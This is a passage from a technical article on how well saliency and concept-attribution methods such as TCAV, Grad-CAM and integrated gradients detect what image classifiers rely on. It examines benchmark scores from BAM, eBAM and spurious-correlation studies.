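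The problem is worst near the output. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that TCAV can only give 0 or 1 at a layer where the rest of the network is a weighted sum plus a constant. There the score for class $k$ is $h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $a$ stands for the layer's activations. The derivative along the concept vector $v$ is

$$\nabla h_k(a) \cdot v = w_k \cdot v$$

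which doesn't depend on the image. If $w_k \cdot v$ is positive, every image counts and the score is 1. If it is negative, the score is 0. It makes no difference whether $w_k \cdot v$ is 5 or 0.0001. In a ResNet-50 this also applies to the output of the last convolutional block, because only averaging and one linear layer come after it. Values in between, such as 0.723, have to come from earlier layers or from averaging over several concept vectors.

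This also makes it hard to say what TCAV's MCS should be. A concept with no influence should score 0.5, as *α-TCAV* (2026) and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) both assume. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that the ideal MCS is then 0.5, the difference between a score of 1 in the network that uses the concept and 0.5 in the network that doesn't. A higher MCS would mean that TCAV scored the dog as evidence against the scene. That could be correct in BAM, because removing the object made the scene classifier slightly more accurate. But TCAV can't distinguish a slight hindrance from a serious one, and either could give an MCS of 1.

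Schrouff and colleagues retrained the object and scene classifiers on BAM and computed TCAV's MCS many times, each with a concept vector from a different random sample of the example images. They compared TCAV with their own variant, which uses the gradient's size instead of its sign. The variant adds up the gradient along the concept's direction between a baseline and the real activations, much as integrated gradients does for pixels. The table gives the median MCS for ResNet-50, with 95% intervals in brackets. For the bedroom, they subtracted the object classifier's score from the scene classifier's.

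| Layer | Dog, signs | Dog, sizes | Bedroom, signs | Bedroom, sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-last | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
| Second-last | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Last | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

At the two deepest layers, the MCS for the dog ranges from 0 to 1, depending on which examples were used to compute the vector. For irrelevant concepts, TCAV usually gave a score near 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. This fits the proof by Aslam and colleagues, since a vector unrelated to the class still has a dot product slightly above or below zero. The bedroom's median of 0.00 at the last layer is a clear failure, because the scene classifier uses the bedroom and the object classifier doesn't.

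The variant that uses sizes is much more stable, but its results depend on the baseline. At the last layer, the dog's MCS is 0.75 with a baseline that removes the concept from the activations, 0.17 with a black image, and 0.05 with activations that leave the network as uncertain as possible. This variant is better for ranking networks than for measuring the dog's importance.

Yang and Kim tried to guard against meaningless vectors with a statistical test. They computed TCAV at several layers, discarded the layers whose scores failed the test, and averaged the rest. This makes sense for the object classifier, but the dog has little or no influence in the scene classifier, and a layer whose score correctly reflects this is likely to fail the test. The average then includes only layers whose scores showed an effect. I suspect that this made TCAV's first place look more secure than it was, but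 I can't tell by how much without the scores of the discarded layers.

A better way of finding the vector makes TCAV's scores more stable but doesn't correct their size. Aslam and colleagues replaced the usual linear classifier with one that amounts to taking the difference between the two groups' average activations, and the scores generally varied less from run to run. At the last layer, where the score is either 0 or 1, this only makes it more certain that each run will give the same score. *Navigating Neural Space* found that the usual classifier can also point the vector in the wrong direction, so that TCAV doesn't fully reflect how much a network depends on a concept. TCAV can therefore understate or exaggerate that dependence, although the experiments with composites mostly show it exaggerating.

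The experiment with pasted letters produced the same pattern as the bathrooms. De Santis and colleagues trained networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images had letters, then tested them on images with the wrong letters. Accuracy fell as the share of training images with letters rose, so the networks had come to rely more on the letters and less on the cucumbers and zebras. TCAV didn't show this shift, because it gave high scores to both the letters and the objects in every network trained with letters. The researchers' own method, which takes sizes into account, mostly tracked the shift.

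Schrouff and colleagues also found a case in which TCAV gave a misleading result without any correlation in the data. They trained a network on the orientation of coloured bars, with colour and orientation independent. Changing a bar's colour altered the output by only 0.0011 on average, but TCAV gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. Red and green were perfectly separable in the network's activations even though the network made almost no use of the difference, so the confusion between presence and reliance can occur inside the network as well as in the picture.

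### Later reruns and transformers

All of these contrast scores come from convolutional networks, except those for the coloured bars, which come from small fully connected ones. Nobody seems to have published an MCS for vision transformers. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) trained a new model on both sets of BAM labels, but it compared the heatmaps by eye and judged them partly by how well they highlighted the object, which is the kind of judgement Yang and Kim had designed their score to replace.

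The most relevant recent comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), which applies 13 methods to eight convolutional and transformer networks. It uses 1,000 ordinary photographs and includes the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. It doesn't include a pair of networks known to rely on the same object to different degrees, so its results can't show whether a method that distinguishes BAM's two classifiers would also distinguish two transformers.

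BAM's images and labels would work unchanged for transformers, but the region scores would need more care. A transformer repeatedly mixes information between image patches, so its internal representation of one patch can contain evidence from elsewhere in the image. De Santis and colleagues give this as a reason for leaving transformers to a later study. A heatmap made from a late layer could be bright on the dog's patches because their representations contain information about the bedroom. An experimenter could check by replacing the bedroom and seeing whether the representations of the dog's patches change.

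## Comparing an image with and without the pasted object

The MCS needs two networks that depend on the same object to different degrees. *BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019), an earlier version of the BAM paper, also proposes a test that needs only the scene classifier. The test compares the heatmap for a composite, such as a dog in a bedroom, with the heatmap for the same bedroom without the dog. It uses the same mask for both images, so in the second image the mask covers the part of the bedroom that the dog had hidden.

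The input dependence rate (IDR) is the share of image pairs in which this region scores lower with the dog than without it:

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,g_c(f_s, x_i^{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_s, x_i^{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

Here $f_s$ is the scene classifier, $g_c$ is the region score, and each term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Only correctly classified images count, as with the MCS. Take five invented pairs:

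| Scene | Region score with dog | Same region without dog | Counts towards the IDR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 0.05 | 0.20 | yes |
| Corn field | 0.10 | 0.12 | yes |
| Bamboo forest | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 0.01 | no |
| Beach | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

The IDR is 60%. Yang and Kim loosely call the remaining 40% the false positive rate. The dog in the kitchen scores only 0.02, so nobody looking at that heatmap would think the network had used the dog. The dog in the bamboo forest scores 0.40 and could easily mislead someone, but the pair counts as a success because the bamboo it covers scored 0.60.

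The IDR depends only on which score is lower, so unlike the MCS, it doesn't favour methods with bright heatmaps. A random mask scores about 50%, which serves as the baseline.

Scaling can still distort the result, because a region's scaled score also depends on the brightest pixel elsewhere in the saliency map. If that pixel is brighter in the map for the image with the dog, the pair can count as a success even though the unscaled saliency inside the region did not change.

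Another weakness of IDR is that it uses a single network, so a method that kept every pasted object dark, whatever the network, would score 100%. Such a method would be badly wrong about the object classifier, and its MCS would be zero. A good IDR therefore means more if the method also has a clearly positive MCS.

### Should the object score lower than what it hides?

The IDR is based on the assumption that the dog matters less to the scene classifier than the pixels behind it. Dogs appear equally often in every scene, so a dog doesn't help the classifier recognise a bedroom, whereas the corner of a bed would. But if the dog covers a blank wall, which doesn't help either, the scores with and without the dog should both be close to zero, and which one is lower is mostly chance.

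Yang and Kim checked the assumption by removing the object. This made the scene classifier slightly more accurate in the final version of the paper, but slightly less accurate in *BIM*, where accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.6%. Both results support the claim that the network doesn't need the object, but only the final version's result suggests that the object makes classification harder.

Changes in confidence, the probability the network assigns to its answer, are better evidence because they can be measured for each image. According to the text of the final version, confidence rises in 86.7% of images when the object is removed, but the accompanying table appears to give that figure for the object classifier, whose scenes were removed, and 79.5% for the scene classifier. Confidence usually rises under either figure, but it doesn't in about 13% or 21% of images, depending on which is correct.

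For those images, the removal test gives no reason to expect a lower score for the dog. A heatmap method that agreed with the test on every image would have an IDR of about 80% or 87%, so a method with 99% isn't necessarily better than one with 85%.

The changes may also be tiny. *BIM* reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scene classifier's outputs with and without the object, which measures how much they differ. When the predicted class stayed the same, the median was 0.000000077. For a network that is 99% sure of its answer, this would correspond to a change of about 0.004 percentage points. For a typical image, the object hardly changes the network's output, so the IDR tests whether a heatmap method gets the direction of a very small difference right.

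### An object that gets in the way

If removing the dog increases the network's confidence, the dog was affecting the output. Whether the dog should have a low saliency score depends on what the scores mean. Some methods are meant to measure support, which is how much a region raises the class score. Others measure sensitivity, which is how strongly a region affects the class score in either direction.

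In a simple additive model, the "bedroom" score is the sum of what each region contributes. Suppose the part of the bedroom that the dog covers contributes +1 when it is visible. The table shows the results for three different dogs.

| Dog's contribution | Change in score when the dog is removed | Lower support | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | dog | dog |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | dog | dog |
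| −3 | +4 | dog | hidden bedroom |

The third dog strongly suppresses "bedroom", so a method that measures sensitivity should give it a higher score than the pixels it hides. The IDR would count that as a mistake, even though this dog, whose removal helps the most, seems to be the best confirmation of the IDR's assumption.

Yang and Kim discard negative attributions. This suits methods whose values measure support for a class, but the positive values in a gradient map don't. A positive gradient means that a brighter pixel would raise the class score, so a dark dog could be lowering the "bedroom" score where the gradient is positive.

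Pasting in a dog changes the scene classifier's accuracy so little that dogs in BAM probably seldom lower the score for the correct scene by much. They could do so often in a network that had learned to treat dogs as evidence against bedrooms, and the IDR would then be a poor test for any method based on absolute values.

### Results in BAM

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest IDRs of the methods that Yang and Kim tested. They recommend these two for applications where false positives are a serious problem, and note that the gradient also requires the least computation, since many of the other methods have to compute gradients anyway. TCAV has no IDR because it describes a whole class, not a single image.

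The result comes from 100 images, so an IDR of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a lead of a few points could easily be due to chance. The test is better for separating the good methods from the bad than for choosing between Grad-CAM and the gradient.

A drop from 0.021 to 0.019 counts as much in the IDR as a drop from 0.8 to 0.1, so the gradient does well here even though its faint heatmaps limited its MCS. Its attributions could therefore reliably change in the right direction, but by too little for a person to see.

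### Results in eBAM

Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Study of Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, the published version of the eBAM study, use the same name for the opposite count. Their IDR is the share of images in which the region scores higher with the object than without it, so lower is better. The values for the scene classifiers are:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
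|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.090 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.201 | 0.027 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.203 | 0.283 |

All five methods beat the 50% baseline. The gradient did best by far, scoring the object higher than the hidden scene in only about one image in 200. This agrees with BAM, and the much larger set of images makes the result unlikely to be due to chance. The gradient also gave the object a much higher score in eBAM's object classifier than in its scene classifier, so it wasn't just giving all objects low scores.

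Grad-CAM's result is less certain. Li and colleagues write that it did worse on ResNet-50, but the table appears to rank it second there and fourth on VGG16. If the table is right, they may have swapped the two networks in the text. Either way, Grad-CAM's ranking depended heavily on the architecture, so its good result on BAM's ResNet-50 may not hold for other networks.

Guided backpropagation varies even more, from 0.201 on ResNet-50 to 0.027 on VGG16. It also distinguished the object and scene classifiers much better on VGG16. Li and colleagues noticed that it highlights the edges of the pasted object, which are irrelevant to classifying the scene.

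Contrastive excitation backpropagation comes last on both networks, although it best distinguished the two classifiers by share of the heatmap. Both results are possible because, on ResNet-50, it gave the object a much lower average score in the scene classifier than in the object classifier, but in about a fifth of the images the object still scored higher than the part of the scene it covered. The method is useful for comparing two networks, but the IDR penalises it for differences that may be barely visible.

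Subtracting eBAM's figures from 1 doesn't always give BAM's version of the IDR, because the two treat ties differently. A heatmap of zeros always produces a tie, since the region scores the same with and without the object. BAM counts this as a failure because it requires the score to fall, while eBAM counts only a rise as a failure. A heatmap of zeros therefore gets the worst possible score in BAM and a perfect score in eBAM. Ties can also occur with real methods such as Grad-CAM, which replaces negative values with zero, so a region can score zero in both images.

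### A dog that leaves the output unchanged

Yang and Kim's third score, the input independence rate (IIR), tests whether a heatmap stays the same when the network's output does. It uses a patch that looks like a dog but hardly affects the output. PyPI provides 100 pictures of bamboo forests for this test, with and without the patch. According to PyPI, the network was trained on scenes with no pasted objects.

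An ordinary cut-out of a dog might change the output, so Yang and Kim start with one and adjust its pixels by gradient descent. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes to it, they minimise

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2 - \eta_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathcal{R}$$

The first term keeps the network's class scores close to their original values. The second rewards a large change to the image, since otherwise the easiest solution would be no patch. Its weight, $\eta_1$, is 0.01. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalises pixel values outside the valid range and changes outside the patch. Because the search starts from a dog, the result still looks like a dog.

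In their example, the dog is clearly visible, but the first term, the squared change in the outputs, is only 0.2, so the outputs changed by about 0.45. How much this matters depends on how sure the network was. If the whole change were in one class's score, it could raise a probability of 50% to about 61%, but a probability of 99% only to about 99.4%.

The IIR is the share of images in which the patch changes the region score by less than a threshold $t$:

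$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g_c(f,x_i+\delta_i)-g_c(f,x_i)|}{g_c(f,x_i)} < t\right]$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10% because larger changes were visible in most methods' heatmaps. They note that the right threshold depends on the application. Four invented images show how the rule works:

| Score without patch | Score with patch | Change | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
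| 0.50 | 0.54 | 8% | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 30% | no |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −30% | no |
| 0.010 | 0.012 | 20% | no |

The IIR here is 25%. Only the second image is a clear false positive. In the third, the patch made the region darker, and in the fourth, the difference is too small to see. If the score without the patch is zero, the change can't be calculated.

For most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient, the patch failed the test in more than 80% of the 100 images. Yang and Kim say these methods wrongly identify the dog as important. The count alone can't establish that, since it includes regions that became darker, but their example heatmaps show the dog clearly, especially with guided backpropagation. The ranking probably doesn't depend on the exact threshold, because averaging the size of the changes gave roughly the same order.

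In the IDR, the dog's score should be low because training has taught the scene classifier to ignore pasted objects. In the IIR, the network has had no such training, and the optimiser has instead fitted the dog to the network. The region may already have had a high score because of the bamboo there. Yang and Kim therefore expect adding the dog to leave the region's score unchanged, whether it was high or low.

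### Why multiplying by the input highlights the patch

Gradient times input multiplies gradients by pixel values, and integrated gradients multiplies them by each pixel's distance from a baseline. A visible patch changes those values, so it can change the heatmap even if the gradients stay the same. Yang and Kim take their result as a reason to question the common practice of multiplying heatmaps by the image.

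The problem occurs even in a linear model with two pixels. One pixel has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −2, and the patch raises both pixel values from 0.3 to 0.9.

| | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel's contribution | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Second pixel's contribution | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Combined contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, average of positive part | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, average of positive part | 0.3 | 0.9 |

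The output doesn't change, because the two contributions cancel. The gradient map doesn't change either, since it consists of the weights. The gradient-times-input attribution triples, so it fails the IIR. In a linear model, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same values as gradient times input, so it fails too.

But the multiplication causes this failure only because the score ignores negative values. For any patch confined to a region $R$ of a linear model, the signed total for gradient times input is

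$$\sum_{i\in R} w_i(x_i+\delta_i)=\sum_{i\in R}w_i x_i+\sum_{i\in R}w_i\delta_i$$

The last sum is the patch's effect on the output. If it is zero, the region's total does not change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. In this case, keeping only positive values discards the information that would have shown the patch to be irrelevant.

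The larger positive value is correct for single pixels, since turning the first pixel black would lower the output by 0.6 without the patch and by 1.8 with it. But someone who sees a bright dog in the heatmap may wrongly conclude that the dog as a whole supports the answer.

Such cancellation is likely in the real test. The optimiser may start with a dog that changes the output, and its objective doesn't require the network to ignore every part of that dog. It can also succeed by balancing parts that raise the class score against parts that lower it. An experimenter could check for this by covering each half of the finished patch in turn. If covering the left half moves the output one way and covering the right half moves it the other way, the network is responding to the patch.

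The linear example also shows how easily the gradient can get a high IIR. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so the gradient's IIR would be 100% even for a patch that changed the answer from "bamboo forest" to "bedroom". In deep networks the gradient does vary between images, but a method can still get a high IIR by reacting too little to changes in the image. For example, a method that produced the same uniform grey heatmap for every image would also have an IIR of 100%.

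### Does an unchanged output mean unchanged importance?

Even without cancellation, a patch can change what the rest of the image contributes. Let $p$ be the evidence for "bamboo forest" in the patch's region and $b$ the evidence in the rest of the picture, and suppose that the network's output is

$$F(p,b)=\min(1,\,p+b)$$

Adding the patch changes $p$ from 0 to 2 and leaves $b$ at 2. The output is 1 with or without it, so the patch meets the IIR's condition. The plain gradient is zero for both regions in both images because the function is flat there.

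With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the region 0 when the patch is absent. When the patch is present, $p+b$ reaches 1 a quarter of the way along the path and the output is flat after that, so the patch and the bamboo each get $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$. The total is still 1, as completeness requires, but half of it has moved from the bamboo to the patch. The plain gradient doesn't show this shift because it is computed only at the end of the path, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains.

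The IIR would count the 0.5 as a false positive, even though the patch can substitute for the rest of the picture. If someone removed all the other bamboo, the output would stay at 1 with the patch and fall to 0 without it. As in the earlier case of a network for which either region is enough, whether the patch matters depends on whether one measures removal or addition. Yang and Kim in effect chose removal by comparing the full image with and without the patch.

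Instead of changing both regions together, one could add the bamboo first and then the patch. The bamboo would get 1 and the patch 0, which the IIR counts as correct. Adding the patch first would give the patch 1 and the bamboo 0. All three answers have the correct total, so completeness can't determine which choice is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out the straight path of integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

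Other methods share this gap with integrated gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that completeness also holds for SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could be added. Grad-CAM has a similar property in a ResNet-50. The network averages the last grid and applies one linear layer, so before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its cells add up to the class score minus a constant. A patch that leaves the score unchanged also leaves that sum unchanged, but individual cells can still rise and fall. Grad-CAM's formula therefore doesn't guarantee that its good IIR on these images will hold on others.

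Another axiom, called dummy, doesn't support the IIR. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* states that an input with no effect on the function gets a score of zero, but "no effect" here means no effect whatever value the input takes. Pixels in the patch's region could change the output if they had other values, so the axiom doesn't apply to them.

Integrated gradients could test what the IIR is meant to test if the baseline were the original image. The two images differ only inside the patch, so every pixel outside it gets zero, and the signed scores inside must add up to the change in the output, which is close to zero. In the example above, the patch would get exactly 0. With a black baseline, the method divides up the difference in output between the patched image and a black image, so a change in the patch's share doesn't by itself prove the method wrong.

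A fairer IIR test would also include a patch that affects the model's output. An experimenter could optimise two dogs of similar size and brightness, one to leave the outputs unchanged and the other to lower the score for "bamboo forest". A method that reports sensitivity should respond more to the second dog. If it responds equally to both, it is responding to the dog's visible presence. A method that responds to neither dog would pass Yang and Kim's version of the test without detecting anything.

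## Testing a model trained to rely on the background

In BAM, the scene classifier should ignore the pasted object. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested the opposite case by training a network to tell birds from dogs in pictures where the background alone was enough to identify the animal. They then checked whether heatmaps highlighted the background.

The researchers used masks to cut out about 5,000 birds and 5,000 dogs, then pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a small network on these images, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They then tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It classified the sky as "bird" or the forest as "dog" in 97% of these pictures. Its accuracy was also 97% with the matching animals in place, so the animals didn't measurably improve it.

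They then computed heatmaps with fifteen methods and compared each heatmap with two target masks. The first mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. A heatmap can match it perfectly only if every background pixel is equally bright, which is too strict, since a network might recognise a bamboo forest by the edges of a few stems. The second, less strict mask is the first mask multiplied by the method's heatmap for the same background without the animal.

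### Structural similarity

The score for each comparison is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to predict how good a compressed image looks to people. A program slides a small window, often 11 by 11 pixels, across both images and computes at each position

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

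Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightness of the two windows, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares texture, meaning how strongly the pixels vary and whether they vary together. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical images and about 0 for unrelated ones.

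Adebayo and colleagues scaled the heatmaps to between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores over 190 images:

| Method | Background-only mask | Mask weighted by own heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP (preset rules) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
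| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Deconvnet | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| PatternNet | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Several of these methods are variations on ones described earlier. Expected gradients is integrated gradients with training images as baselines instead of a black image. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values by fitting a simple model, as LIME does. VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps that SmoothGrad averages. Deconvnet is closely related to guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the layers and divides it among the units at each step. PatternNet and PatternAttribution do something similar after estimating which part of the input is signal and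 which is noise.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the scores on both masks that the methods can identify a background the network relies on. But VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad have by far the lowest scores on the first mask and the two highest on the second, which suggests that neither set of scores measures how good a method is.

### Why the ranking reverses

Squared SmoothGrad squares every SmoothGrad value. This removes the signs but otherwise keeps the pixels in the same order, so if the sky ranked above the bird before squaring, it still does afterward. Yet the score on the first mask falls from 0.63 to 0.063.

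The two methods probably score low because their heatmaps are mostly dark, not because they highlight the animals. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, and smaller numbers shrink by a larger factor. Suppose a heatmap has the value 0.2 everywhere on the sky, where the mask has the value 1. Neither window has any texture, so the score depends only on the brightness fraction and is about 0.38. Squaring lowers the sky's value to 0.04 and the score to 0.08. VarGrad probably has the same problem, since variances are also made up of squared quantities.

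On the second mask, dark heatmaps don't lower a method's score, because its target is also dark. They can even raise the score. If a heatmap has the value 0.5 in some window and the target has 0.2, the brightness fraction is 0.69. Dividing both values by 100 raises it to 0.93, because the constant $c_1$ now outweighs the difference. A completely black heatmap would score a perfect 1. VarGrad's 0.98 may therefore mean that it found the background, or that its heatmaps contained little to compare.

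The second mask is also partly circular, since the target comes from the method under test. A method that drew the same pattern for every picture and every network would match the target exactly outside the animal. If the animal covered a fifth of the picture, this method would score about 0.8 overall, which is within the range of the fifteen real methods.

Some real methods come close to this. In another experiment in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a VGG16 with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The heatmaps of guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and LRP with preset rules hardly changed when the upper layers had random weights. These five methods scored between 0.80 and 0.85 on the second mask. The bird-and-dog network has a different architecture, but a high score on this mask is not much evidence that a method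 reflects what the network learned.

The test is only partly circular, because the target comes from a picture without the animal and is zero where the animal is pasted. A method that highlighted the dog whenever one was present would score worse on the dog's region, and probably on the forest too, because scaling would make the forest darker in the heatmap. A high score therefore shows that the background's part of the heatmap stayed much the same when the animal was added. This should happen if the network ignores the animal, but it also happens if the method hardly responds to changes in the picture.

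The first mask avoids the circularity but doesn't measure the ranking of the two regions either. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere gives the animal and the background equal importance, yet it would score about 0.8 if the animal covered a fifth of the picture, which is better than any of the fifteen methods. The paper's baseline, random noise, scored 0.000003, so beating it is easy. Comparing the two regions by their mean or their attribution share would have measured the ranking more directly.

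### Did the network use only the background?

The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network needed it. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. There is then no single correct heatmap, as with the imaginary network for which either the gull or the lake was enough. A method that highlights part of the dog may be right, though scoring with either mask counts this as a mistake.

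The animal's outline can also be a clue, as with ImageNet-9's silhouettes. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a heatmap covers the forest right up to the dog's edge, the network may have used the shape of that edge.

Their remedy for the first problem is to change the labels. For each picture, the experimenter keeps the original label with probability $r$ and otherwise flips it, then chooses the background to match the new label. A network that doesn't use the background can expect an accuracy of at most

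$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$, half of the birds are labelled "dog" and appear in front of bamboo. Recognising a bird therefore doesn't help predict the label, so a network with 97% accuracy must be using the background.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of similar bird species, using artificial changes such as watermarks, stripes of noise and blurred edges instead of new backgrounds. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, which was possible only by using the artificial change. Nearly all of the heatmap should then have fallen in the area where the change could appear. SHAP did best, but it placed an average of only 69% of its attribution in that area, even when the area covered 40% of the picture. No method came consistently close to 100%. The methods looked worse in this test than they had with birds and dogs, where it was less certain what the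 network used.

### Would people reject the network?

Even a correct heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. This study used a different network, a ResNet-50 that distinguishes ten dog breeds. The flawed version was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and sand dunes for Newfoundlands.

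The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw four breeds at a time, with the network's answers and heatmaps, and rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Flawed network, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
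| Normal network, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Flawed network, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps clearly preferred the normal network. Those who saw integrated gradients heatmaps rated the flawed network slightly higher on average. Most participants noticed that the flawed network's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended selling it anyway.

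Participants were much harsher on networks with other faults. A network trained on random labels had median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly rejected it because its answers were wrong. The network that had learned the backgrounds was harder to detect because the test pictures had those same backgrounds, so its answers would mostly have been right.

The ratings don't show how much the heatmaps helped, because nobody rated the networks from the answers alone, and participants saw different pictures for the normal and flawed networks. A participant who saw every Chihuahua in front of the same sky might have become suspicious without any heatmap.

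### False alarms

The test with birds and dogs has no control like BAM's second network. Here, the control would be a network that does not use the background.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added this control in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They trained each flawed network on images in which one class had an artificial signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured reliance by adding the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction changed to the signal's class. They called a network flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

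The table gives the SSIM between each method's heatmaps and a mask that covers only the hospital tag. Both networks receive pictures with the tag, but only the flawed one relies on it.

| Pictures | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | flawed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hands | flawed | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
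| Hands | normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | flawed | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Guided backpropagation has the highest scores for both the flawed and the normal networks, so it would look like the best method in a test of only the flawed networks, but it raises the most false alarms. All four methods also score well on dogs for the flawed networks, but the scores hardly change when the network doesn't use the tag, and the gradient's is higher. The methods separate the two networks best on hands, where integrated gradients has a difference of 0.21.

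SSIM probably exaggerates the false alarms. A hospital tag is small, so most of the mask is black, and a mostly dark heatmap gets a high score whether or not it highlights the tag. The gradient's score of 0.76 therefore doesn't prove that the gradient highlighted a tag the network ignored. The same dark areas also raise the scores for the flawed networks, so those scores aren't good evidence of detection either.

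Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two networks' heatmaps directly. The heatmaps should differ most when the tag is present, because that is when the networks behave differently. But in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, the heatmaps were more alike with the tag than without it. For integrated gradients on dogs, for example, the similarity was 0.68 with the tag and 0.39 without it.

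In their study with 200 people, the group that saw only the networks' answers gave the flawed network a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median fell to 3, while the normal network's stayed at 4, so the heatmaps did make people somewhat more suspicious of the flawed network. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the median was still 3 when participants had been warned about possible artificial signals. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed network, with a median of 2.

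### Background blur

When a network relies on a background being blurred, a heatmap can at best highlight the background. It can't show that the lack of sharp detail matters, rather than the scene. Someone who sees a bright area around a dog could easily conclude that the network had learned to recognise lawns.

The four methods rarely got even that far. For networks that relied on blur, Adebayo and colleagues report the following similarities between the heatmaps and a mask of the blurred region:

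| Pictures | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Hands | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The flawed network's heatmaps resembled those of a normal network more than they resembled the mask. For blurred pictures, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps ranged from 0.33 to 0.73 and was higher than the corresponding score in the table for every method and dataset.

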